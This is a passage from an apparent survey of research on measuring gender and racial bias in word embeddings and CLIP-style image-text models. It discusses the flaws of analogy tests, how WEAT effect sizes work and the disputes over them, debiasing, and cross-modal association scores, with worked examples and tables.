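Researchers already had doubts about the analogy task before anyone used it to study bias. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. In puzzles such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to ?", when the search was allowed to return words from the puzzle itself, it returned the third word ("scream") in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in 5%. The search method, 3COSADD, adds a candidate's similarities to the second and third words, so their order makes no difference, and "man is to woman as doctor is to ?" is the same query as "man is to doctor as woman is to ?".

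With the ban in place, the search may return the nearest neighbour of the third word. Linzen measured this by ignoring the first two words. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, since the word closest to "banana" tends to be "bananas". Subtracting the difference that 3COSADD adds still gave the right plural 45% of the time. Over the whole test, 3COSADD scored 0.60, against 0.24 for the nearest neighbour and 0.31 for a version that ignored only the first word. 3COSADD also beat these simpler methods in every category, so the difference between the first two words does contribute, but a high score can't be credited to that difference alone.

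Linzen also reversed the puzzles, and accuracy on well-known capitals dropped from 0.90 to 0.53. If Athens and Greece differ in the same way as other capitals and their countries, going from country to capital should be as easy as going from capital to country.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder set of 98,000 puzzles covering 40 relations. They found that 3COSADD performs worse the farther the answer is from the input words. They also found that the ban on returning input words sometimes excludes the correct answer in ordinary puzzles. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to ?" is "white", which is banned because it is an input word.

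The differences between related words are also less regular than the king-and-queen example suggests. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten other pairs of verbs. Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", and "tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the search without the ban returns an input word mainly because the differences between pairs are not similar enough for the arithmetic to reach a new word. A review of analogy research, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), still lists these problems with the method.

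A different formula helps only a little. 3COSMUL, which Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proposed in 2014, multiplies the similarities instead of adding them:

cos(d, b) · cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying makes it harder for one large similarity to outweigh the others. Linzen found an average gain of 0.03 over 3COSADD, and Rogers and colleagues found that 3COSMUL, too, depends on the answer being nearby.

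Rogers and colleagues had more success with a method called LRCos, which learns from many pairs at once. To find the counterpart of "king", it first trains a classifier on words such as "sister" and "wife", and then looks for a word close to "king" that the classifier also labels female. LRCos was much more accurate than 3COSADD, and was just as accurate without the ban as with it. The vectors therefore contain information about relations that 3COSADD fails to recover, so a failed analogy is poor evidence that an association is absent. A successful analogy is also poor evidence that the association is strong.

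### Choices that change the answer

Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the ban in an appendix, where they add that the standard method often returns a near-synonym of the input word. When they used the standard approach to search for whole pairs that differ in the same way as "she" and "he", it returned pairs such as "petite" and "diminutive", or "seventh inning" and "eighth inning". This was one reason they designed their own score for pairs, which paired "petite" with "lanky" instead.

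The analogy in their title nevertheless came from 3COSADD. According to Nissim and colleagues, the pair score could not have produced it, because Bolukbasi and colleagues applied that score only to the 50,000 most frequent entries, which did not include "computer_programmer". The analogy is the paper's most famous example, but it is also missing from the published list of 150 pairs that crowd workers rated in the paper's main test.

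The pair score is less open to selective questioning than 3COSADD, as Nissim and colleagues acknowledge, since the researcher supplies only "she" and "he". But like 3COSADD, it cannot return "doctor" for both sexes, because the difference between a word and itself is zero, which has no direction to compare with the difference between "she" and "he".

The result also depends on two settings: the size of the vocabulary and the greatest distance allowed between the two words of a pair. Nissim and colleagues varied both for "man is to doctor as woman is to ?":

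| Distance limit | 10,000 or 25,000 entries | 50,000 entries | 100,000 or 250,000 entries | 500,000 entries or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

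Bolukbasi and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a limit of 1.0, which gives "midwife", as in the midwife–doctor pair on their published list. A limit of 0.8 requires a cosine of at least 0.68 between the two words and gives the harmless "doctors". A limit of 1.2 requires a cosine of only 0.28 and gives "woman", which isn't an occupation. There is no correct answer to tune these settings against. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the limit because it often worked well in practice, and gave no reason for the 50,000-word cutoff.

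The pair score also explains how "brilliant" became the male counterpart of "lovely", although 3COSADD ranks "magnificent", "marvelous", "splendid" and six other words above it. The likely reason is that the score measures only direction once a pair is within the distance limit, so a closer synonym does not score higher for being closer. The score therefore favours the word whose difference from "lovely" is most purely a difference of gender. This is useful for finding gendered contrasts but provides little evidence of which word the embedding offers as the best match. An early draft by Nissim and colleagues attributed the result to the distance limit removing words too close to "lovely", but the limit removes only words that are too far away.

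Even "gynecologist" is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the gender of the doctor or of the patients. When Nissim and colleagues queried the embedding with "man is to doctor as dog is to ?", it returned "veterinarian", which concerns the patients. Such queries don't specify the relation, so a reader who expects a stereotype about women's jobs will tend to see one.

A mistake in work on racial bias shows how much such expectations can mislead researchers. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard debiasing to race and religion, using word2vec vectors trained on posts by American Reddit users. The analogy in their title came from a reversed query. They meant to query "black is to criminal as caucasian is to ?", but their code ran "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ?", and they picked "police" from the top answers. The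 result therefore matched "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police", the reverse of the title. Nissim and colleagues take the episode as a warning about how easily one can find a biased analogy when looking for one.

Manzini and colleagues corrected the query in later versions, where "lawful" replaced "police". They also trained five embeddings on the same data, kept only analogies that appeared in all five, and checked that each still worked when reversed. But a word passed the reversal check if it was anywhere in the top ten. Nissim and colleagues reran the six analogies in the second version. In five of them, an input word would have ranked above the published answer, and in three, the ordinary code ranked a different word first. They could not reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies in the third version. They recommend that anyone who reports a lower-ranked answer also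 print every answer above it.

### What the criticism leaves standing

None of this affects the ranking of occupations from "he" to "she". The position of "nurse" in that ranking is a single number calculated from the vectors for "nurse", "he" and "she". The calculation doesn't involve a vocabulary search, banned words or a distance limit, and a neutral occupation can score zero. The correlations with crowd workers' ratings and between two embeddings are both based on this ranking, so they hold even without the analogies. They are also the better starting point for a comparison with CLIP, where vector arithmetic raises further problems.

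The crowd's verdicts on the 150 pairs are more vulnerable to this criticism. The workers' judgments are still valid, but the share of pairs they judged stereotyped depends on the distance limit and the vocabulary as well as the embedding.

Comparing two analogy answers produced under the same rules can still provide evidence. After hard debiasing, "he is to doctor as she is to ?" gives "physician" instead of "nurse". The ban on returning input words applied both times, so it can't explain the change. Debiasing makes each neutral word equally similar to "he" and "she", so only similarity to "doctor" decides among them. "Physician" is thus roughly what Linzen's nearest-neighbour test would return, and "nurse" had ranked above it because of the difference between its similarities to "she" and "he".

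Swapping "man" and "woman" gives a similar comparison without altering the vectors. Nissim and colleagues lifted the ban and printed the top ten answers in both directions. "Doctor" came first in each, followed for women by gynecologist, nurse, doctors, physician, pediatrician, nurse practitioner, obstetrician, ob-gyn and midwife, and for men by physician, doctors, surgeon, dentist, cardiologist, neurologist, neurosurgeon, urologist and "Doctor" with a capital letter. Gynecologists and midwives may be on the women's list because their patients are female, but that hardly explains why nurses are on that list too, or why surgeons and cardiologists are only on the men's.

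In the version of their paper published in 2020, Nissim and colleagues repeat that the biases are real and that researchers need to address them. They add that the usual way of using analogies has exaggerated some biases that may not exist and perhaps hidden others.

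## Association tests for words and the dispute over what they measure

The criticism of analogies does not apply to the ranking of occupations from "he" to "she", which uses only the similarities between a few words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced a broader test based on the same idea at about the same time as Bolukbasi and colleagues' work, and *Science* published the paper the following year. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, averages similarities over groups of words, so the result does not depend on any single word. It became the most common measure of bias in word embeddings, and researchers later adapted it to images and to CLIP. Critics have since questioned its effect size, its word lists and how well it predicts what finished systems do.

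### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. People tend to respond faster when the same key stands for two categories they associate with each other, such as "female" and "family". WEAT uses cosine similarities in place of reaction times.

The test takes two groups of target words, X and Y, and two groups of attribute words, A and B. X might hold words about mathematics and Y words about the arts, with male terms in A and female terms in B. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

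s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d is the gap between the two target groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is a small test with invented cosines and two target words per group:

| Target word | Mean cosine with "he" and "man" | Mean cosine with "she" and "woman" | Score s |
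|---|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.18 | 0.12 | +0.06 |
| geometry | 0.14 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| poetry | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| dance | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The math words average +0.04 and the arts words −0.04, a gap of 0.08. The four scores average 0, so their standard deviation is the square root of (0.0036 + 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0036)/4, or 0.0447. The effect size is 0.08/0.0447 = 1.79. Some researchers use the sample standard deviation instead, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) does. Here that means dividing the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4, which gives an effect size of 1.55. With sixteen target words, the two versions differ by only about 3%.

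In the first version, d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. It reaches 2 when all the words within each group have the same score. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large. That convention comes from a formula that divides by the spread within each group and has no upper limit, so a WEAT score of 0.8 is not quite equivalent.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the result. It splits the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how many splits give a larger difference than the real one. Four words allow six splits. None gives a larger difference than the real one, so the formula gives p = 0, although the real split would rank first by chance one time in six. With eight words per group there are 12,870 splits, so ranking near the top is much stronger evidence that the result is not due to chance.

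### Careers, sciences and real jobs

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors that the Stanford team had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from earlier studies of people, which gives each result a human counterpart:

| Association tested | d in the embedding | d in people | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 | 38,797 |
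| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with the arts | 1.06 | 0.82 | 28,108 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with the arts | 1.24 | 1.47 | 83 |

Each list had eight words. The career words included "executive" and "salary", and the family words "home" and "wedding". The p-value was below 0.001 for the first test and about 0.01 for the other two. An effect size of 1.81 means that the male and female names barely overlap in their scores. Caliskan and colleagues warn that effect sizes for people and for embeddings have different interpretations, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. The table therefore doesn't show that the embedding is more biased than people about careers and less biased about science. They also repeated all their tests on the Google News vectors and again found significant, large effects.

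To compare the embedding with the labour market, they then scored 50 occupations, from "plumber" to "hygienist", by their similarity to eight female and eight male terms. This time they divided each score by the spread of that occupation's own cosines, so it didn't depend on the other occupations. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 US statistics, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The match between words and jobs is slightly rough because the method works only with single words, so "chemical engineer" became "engineer". For 50 names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jordan, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of people with each name who are women.

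A correlation of 0.90 shows that the scores contain real information about gender. It also makes the word "bias" harder to interpret, because the embedding's association of "nurse" with women may reflect a stereotype, the actual share of nurses who are women, or both. Under Bolukbasi and colleagues' definition, "nurse" should be gender-neutral whatever the cause.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) extended the comparison over time in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, using embeddings trained on a century of text. They found that the gender leanings of occupations followed the percentage of women who worked in them. Some stereotypes weakened over the period while others grew stronger. Historians can thus use old text to estimate associations among people who can no longer be surveyed.

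In 2019 Chandler May and colleagues adapted the test to encoders that produce a vector for a whole string, as CLIP's text encoder does. Their version, SEAT, places each word in simple sentences such as "This is a nurse" and runs the same calculation on the sentence vectors. A later version, iEAT, uses images.

### A large effect from a small gap

Dividing the gap by the spread makes d a measure of how cleanly the two groups of words separate, regardless of the gap's absolute size. If every score in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the gap between math and arts words would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008, but d would still be 1.79.

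Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, took this to its limit with one target word per group. The standard deviation of two scores is exactly half the distance between them, so d has to be 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. They then picked the attribute words to get whichever answer they wanted:

| Target words | Attribute words | Gap | d | Apparent result |
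|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" is more male |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | "dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "dog" is more female |

The paper describes these results as highly significant, with p = 0, but that part of the argument is weak. Two words allow only two splits, and the formula counts only splits that score higher than the real one, so p can only be 0 or 0.5. If the formula also counted the real split, p would never fall below 0.5. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words per group in their gender tests, which makes a d near 2 less likely to arise by chance. The table does show that reasonable-looking attribute words can reverse a result, and that a gap of 0.001 can produce the maximum score.

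Real tests with full lists can also rest on small gaps. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, reran the ten original WEATs and reported the parts that d combines. Their multilevel test gives results at three levels. It starts with the ordinary d, then calculates a separate effect size for each target group, and finally lists the average cosine of each target group with each attribute group. For mathematics and the arts, d was 1.05, and the average cosines were:

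| | Male terms | Female terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math words | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| Arts words | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

The gap behind this "large" effect is about 0.02. It yields a d of 1.05 because the scores of the individual words also vary by only about 0.02. The table also shows a much bigger difference that d does not reflect. Arts words are more similar than math words to both male terms (by 0.13) and female terms (by 0.15).

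The middle level of ML-EAT also scores each target group separately, because a large d doesn't show which way each one leans. Math and arts scores of +0.05 and +0.01 produce the same gap as +0.02 and −0.02, but in the first case both groups lean male. Each group can lean toward one attribute, the other or neither, so a test has nine possible patterns. Wolfe and colleagues found that none of the original tests of social bias showed the pattern people usually assume, in which the two groups lean toward opposite attributes.

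A small gap in cosine similarity can still matter, because a search engine that sorts results by cosine will always put a result scoring 0.24 above one scoring 0.23. Whether the difference matters depends on what else affects the ranking, which neither d nor the raw cosines measure.

### Which words stand for a group

Association tests represent concepts such as "female" or "career" with lists of words that someone has to choose. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers. Some came from psychology, others from census data, crowd workers or the researchers' own reading, and seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier bias research. One list for "domestic work" contained "mom" and "mum", which almost guarantees a link with women. A list for "unpleasant" contained "cancer", which may appear more often in text about some groups than others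 for medical reasons.

To test how much the choice of word list matters, researchers trained embeddings on Goodreads book reviews and measured how close several published lists of female words lay to unpleasant words. One list had "woman", "girl", "she", "mother" and "gal", while another had "lady", "nun", "heroine" and "actress". The results were similar across lists for reviews of romances but varied widely for reviews of history and biography, so a scholar comparing how the two genres portray women could reach different conclusions with different lists.

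Some lists also capture gender better than others. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that each pair of lists defines, then scored how far apart the two lists fell in that ranking, from 0 to 1. Lists of family terms such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. A pair contrasting words like "countrywoman" and "witches" with words like "countryman" and "wizards" scored 0.375.

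The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which finds a gender direction from matched word pairs, has a similar weakness, because a dominant direction is weak evidence that the method has captured the intended concept. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, so that "she" might be matched with "John", no single direction dominated any longer, which supports the original finding. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the main direction explained more of the variation than it had with the correct pairs.

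Antoniak and Mimno consider such lists probably unavoidable, and recommend that researchers explain where their words come from and repeat each test with alternative lists. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes an algorithm that chooses the words automatically, generating association tests from an embedding and a list of names. Crowd workers judged the resulting biases largely consistent with human stereotypes. This makes it unlikely that the associations exist only because researchers hand-picked the words, though it doesn't show that any particular list is reliable.

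### Word frequency and the shape of the space

A neutral word can also look gendered because one attribute word is more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues trace this to vector length, which depends on word frequency. Suppose the vector for "door" has length 2 and a dot product of 1 with the vectors for both "male" and "female", which makes "door" neutral by the measure that word2vec fits. If the "male" vector has length 2 and the "female" vector has length 2.5, the cosines are 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 and 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20, so "door" appears to lean male.

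They thought the problem often went unnoticed in gender tests because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) gives word counts from English Wikipedia that only partly support this assumption. "Girl" and "boy" are close, at 142,000 and 124,000, but "man" is nearly twice as common as "woman", and "he" appears 11.8 million times compared with 3.5 million for "she".

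Valentini and colleagues tested the effect by shuffling the words of Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but removed genuine associations, and training new embeddings on the result. They did this five times and averaged the scores. Common words still scored as male in both word2vec and GloVe, with large effects for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec. Only about one in twenty words in their vocabulary is common enough to show the large effect, but researchers tend to test familiar words.

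How much word frequency distorts a WEAT score depends on the words being compared. If math words and arts words are equally common, the distortion shifts both groups' averages in the same direction, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it. If one group is much more common, the distortion does not cancel out. The correlation with employment is hard to explain by frequency, since the frequency of job titles would have to track the share of men who hold those jobs. Historical comparisons need more care, because a change in how often writers use "she" could shift the scores even if women appeared in the same contexts as before.

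Valentini and colleagues suggest comparing pointwise mutual information instead, calculated directly from the text. In the shuffled text, this measure leaned slightly male at every frequency but showed no clear trend. However, it counts only words that appear near each other, so it misses the indirect patterns that make "nurse" female in an embedding despite the phrase "male nurse".

The distribution of the vectors can distort cosines too. In many models the vectors cluster in one part of the space, so even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.19 between randomly sampled vectors in a GloVe model and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A WEAT cancels out an equal increase in all cosines, but clustering can affect some words more than others. Ono and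 colleagues corrected for it by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten standard WEATs on seven models before and after the correction. In more than 30% of the 70 cases, a significant result became insignificant or the reverse, and some effect sizes rose while others fell.

For the most crowded models, the corrected cosines agreed better with standard benchmarks of similarity in meaning, which is evidence in their favour. But no benchmark exists for the true amount of bias, so which version is right remains unsettled. The problem matters for CLIP because its caption embeddings have an average cosine of about 0.5 with one another, far above the figure for GloVe.

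### Gender that remains after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, raised a different objection, more about the gender direction than about WEAT. They tested whether hard debiasing, which removes that direction from neutral words, also removes the information about gender. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original Google News vectors, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and 50% for guessing.

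Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words to predict whether a word had originally leaned male or female. It was correct for 88.9% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98.3% when it used the original vectors. They found the same weakness in a version of GloVe that another team had trained to confine gender to a single coordinate, where the classifier was correct for 96.5% of words.

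This is because debiasing hardly changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". After debiasing, the number of originally male-leaning words near a job title correlated at 0.61 with the title's original bias, compared with 0.75 before. WEAT also detected the remaining bias when Gonen and Goldberg used people's names in place of words like "he" and "she". The tests of career, mathematics and science all remained significant, although science only just (p = 0.047).

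These clusters may reflect subject matter. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female ones "bra" and "breastfeeding", so an algorithm could separate many of them by distinguishing sport from clothing and childcare. Either way, a program that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster, and so favour men without using any explicitly gendered word. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more likely route to discrimination than the famous analogies, though they did not build such a program.

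Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this as indirect bias and had claimed only modest success against it. Ethayarajh and colleagues partly defend the method by proving that removing gender from word2vec or GloVe vectors can be equivalent to training on text with no gender bias, but only with respect to the chosen word pairs. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the word counts perfectly, that every direction along which the pairs differ is removed, and that the vectors keep their original lengths. Hard debiasing as published meets none of these conditions exactly, and even a version that did would guarantee nothing about pairs outside the list, such as "policeman" and "policewoman".

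### Predicting what a system does

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked whether a lower WEAT score means a fairer product. They trained hundreds of models on embeddings from word2vec and fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. They varied the bias by removing up to 5% of the training text or adjusting the trained vectors, either to weaken stereotypes or to strengthen them. They avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves stereotyped words clustered by gender. Each time, they measured the WEAT score and then the errors of a system that used the embedding.

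One system decided which person a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". A biased system makes more mistakes when the right answer, here the farmer, goes against the stereotype than when it fits. Higher WEAT scores correlated moderately with a larger difference in errors for word2vec, but there was no significant correlation for fastText.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no overall relationship between WEAT scores and gender bias in systems that detect hate speech in English tweets. When they compared how often the systems caught attacks on women and attacks on men, the correlation was positive if they had altered the vectors and negative if they had altered the text. For Spanish hate-speech detection, they found no positive correlation under any condition. They conclude that developers should not use WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method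 works and should test the finished system instead.

The pronoun test uses much the same career words as WEAT, so the exception for word2vec suggests that a WEAT score is more likely to predict a system's behaviour when the system's task is close to the comparison WEAT makes. In all these experiments, another network learned from the embedding, so the negative result may not extend to systems that use cosine similarities directly, as those built on CLIP often do.

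### What survived the dispute

The best evidence that the associations are more than a side effect of cosines comes from one of WEAT's sharpest critics. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association, which is simply the dot product of a word's vector with the gender direction. It doesn't divide by the lengths of the words' vectors or by the spread of other words' scores, which avoids both the frequency problem they identified and the automatic score of 2. It also has a counterpart that one can calculate from word counts, so they could compare an embedding with the text that produced it. They did this with word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, where negative scores mean female:

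| | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | +0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

"Nurse" and "housekeeper" are strongly female on this measure too, and the embedding exaggerates their female association in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the neighbours that "nurse" shares with female words. Exactly how much the embedding exaggerates depends on two constants they had to estimate. On average, it did not exaggerate the gender association of the 200 randomly chosen neutral words. "Doctor", which many published analogies treat as male, leaned slightly female.

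The dispute casts more doubt on the scores than on the associations themselves. Word2vec and GloVe agree closely on which occupations lean female (a correlation of 0.88 in the tests by Caliskan and colleagues), and that order matches employment statistics and, less closely, the stereotypes that crowd workers report. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for describing bias in human texts. But the score can't support a claim that one embedding is twice as biased as another because its d is twice as large, or that a product has become fairer because d has fallen.

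## The case that image-text models hold the same associations

The best-supported finding about word embeddings is the order in which they rank occupations from most male to most female. If image-text models hold the same associations, CLIP should produce a similar order. It largely does for text, since the gender leanings of occupation words in CLIP follow the share of women in each job, though less closely than in GloVe. There is less evidence from photographs, but in the clearest experiment, which used one set of pictures of medical staff, CLIP scored the men higher for "doctor" and the women higher for "nurse".

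### Models that combine a word with a picture

*Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) adapted WEAT and its sentence version, SEAT, to models that process pictures and text together. The paper came out the year before CLIP and tested VisualBERT and ViLBERT, which extend Google's language model BERT. Each model takes a picture and a caption as one input, so its vector for "lawyer" changes with the picture. CLIP encodes pictures and text separately, so a picture does not affect its vector for a word. The results show that training on pictures does not prevent gender associations, but they are not evidence about CLIP itself.

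The researchers first searched for test pictures in COCO and Conceptual Captions, two collections of captioned photographs that the models had trained on. Neither was diverse enough for most of the tests, so they added top results from Google Images, for a total of 10,228 pictures. The test of gender and occupation used 960 of the Google pictures.

Ross and colleagues designed three tests that differ in the pictures accompanying the words. The mixed-picture test pairs each occupation word, such as "lawyer" or "teacher", with photographs of both men and women in that job, and measures whether "man" and "woman" lie closer to different occupations. The matched-picture test compares "man" only with occupation words paired with photographs of men, and "woman" only with those paired with photographs of women. A photograph of a female lawyer should bring "lawyer" closer to "woman", so if pictures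 could outweigh the stereotype, the effect size in this test would fall to about zero. The third test estimates how much language and vision each contribute.

These are the effect sizes for gender and occupation when the caption is a single word, from the 2020 paper and from the revised version of 2021:

| Model | Mixed pictures (2020) | Matched pictures (2020) | Mixed pictures (2021) | Matched pictures (2021) |
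|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.02 | −0.77 |
| ViLBERT | 1.80 | 1.77 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| LXMERT | not tested | not tested | 1.56 | 1.33 |
| VL-BERT | not tested | not tested | 1.00 | −1.74 |

In the 2020 figures, both VisualBERT and ViLBERT linked occupations with gender, and pictures that went against the stereotype barely weakened the association. Ross and colleagues added two models in the revised version, and the numbers for the original two changed a great deal. VisualBERT's association almost vanished. With matched pictures, ViLBERT's association fell to nearly zero, and that of VL-BERT, one of the added models, reversed.

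Ross and colleagues nevertheless kept their conclusion that such pictures help little. Their results for words inside a sentence support it better, since matched pictures lowered the effect size only from 0.98 to 0.90 in VisualBERT and from 1.53 to 1.46 in ViLBERT. So whether a picture can correct the association depends on which vector one measures. The test pictures matter too. In the 2020 version, VisualBERT scored 0.91 on Google pictures but −0.07 on COCO pictures.

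The two versions also differ on where the associations come from. The 2020 paper attributes them mostly to language. For the revision, the team hid either the key words or the people in the pictures and measured again. ViLBERT's effect size for occupations was 1.08 with the words hidden and 0.91 with the people hidden, so either input was enough to produce the association. The revised paper concludes that both contribute, with language contributing more in some models.

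Ross and colleagues report that associations in image-text models are at least as strong as those in language-only models. They had hoped that the different biases in vision and language might weaken each other. They suspect the associations are this strong because collections of captioned pictures are much smaller and less varied than collections of text.

### Pictures without words

Ross and colleagues took all their vectors from the language side of the models, but Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan (2021) used only images. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) uses pictures for both the groups and the attributes. For a photograph of a woman, it takes the average cosine with pictures that stand for careers and subtracts the average cosine with pictures that stand for family. It then calculates the effect size in the same way as the test for words. They applied the test to models trained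 on unlabeled ImageNet photographs and found several associations known from tests of people, including some about gender and race.

The test is small, with about 600 pictures, of which about 500 concern gender and race, according to *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023). A picture also shows more than the concept it is meant to represent. A photograph of a man in a suit may resemble a picture of an office because of the suit, and removing clothes and background from a photograph is harder than choosing a plain word.

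The result means that captions may not be the only source of gender associations in CLIP. If photographs alone can produce these associations, neutral captions would not be enough to prevent them.

### Which occupations CLIP assigns to men and women

OpenAI had already found in an audit that CLIP gave men and women different occupational labels. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) then tested CLIP in *Multimodal Bias*. They searched Google Images for "man" and "woman" in nine regions of the world, using a major language of each region and a connection that appeared to come from there. The searches returned 1,260 pictures, half for each word, and the researchers removed cartoons, duplicates and group pictures by hand. CLIP matched each remaining photograph to the closest of 100 occupations.

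The most frequent labels for men were chief executive officer, musician, hairdresser, filmmaker and engineer. For women they were beautician, housekeeper, jewellery maker, librarian and student. "Beautician" and "housekeeper" made up 43% of the women's labels, while the men's were spread more evenly. Apart from "hairdresser", the lists fit the usual stereotypes. But the method makes CLIP assign an occupation to every face, even when nothing in the photograph shows one, so make-up or a formal jacket could determine the label.

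Next, Mandal and colleagues ran a WEAT on the labels. The target groups were the most frequent labels for men and the most frequent labels for women, and the attributes were words such as "he" and "father" or "she" and "mother". CLIP's text encoder produced all the vectors, so this step compares text with text. The effect size for occupations is 1.47 in the paper's table but 1.96 in its text, and either would count as large. The occupations CLIP assigned to photographs of men are also closer to male words, so CLIP associates these occupations with men in both images and text.

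As with word embeddings, a large effect size can correspond to a small difference in cosine similarity. Among the top adjectives, "feminine" leaned most strongly female, yet its average cosine similarity with female words was only 0.007 higher than with male words.

The comparison with real jobs is more informative. Using US data, Mandal and colleagues found that an occupation's leaning toward male words correlated at −0.78 with the percentage of women in the job and at 0.68 with the median salary. For 50 occupations in GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between female leaning and the percentage of women. The lists of jobs differ, so the −0.78 and 0.90 are not strictly comparable, but both are strong and link female leaning to jobs with more women. This is good evidence that CLIP's text encoder ranks occupations much as a word embedding does. It is weaker evidence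 about photographs, which were used only to select the labels.

### A cross-modal score worked by hand

To measure the association between images and text directly, one can compare a text with photographs of men and of women:

score(t) = mean of cos(t, v) over photographs of men − mean of cos(t, v) over photographs of women

Here t is the vector of the text and v the vector of a photograph. A positive score means that the text lies closer to the men. With two photographs of each sex and invented cosines, the calculation looks like this:

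| Text | Man 1 | Man 2 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person working as a nurse" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 |
| "a person working as a mechanic" | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 − 0.20 = +0.03 |

The sign of a single score can be misleading. Suppose the photographs of women were sharper and so scored 0.04 higher with every text. The scores would become −0.07 and −0.01, and even "mechanic" would appear to lean female, but the difference between the two texts would still be 0.06. Comparing two texts on the same photographs is therefore safer than reading either score alone.

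Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, used four versions of CLIP to apply this formula to 220 cropped photographs of faces, half of them men's, and 150 short phrases about jobs and activities. To estimate what chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the faces into two random groups and recalculated the scores. The real scores were on average 1.84 to 2.00 times as large as the shuffled ones, depending on the model.

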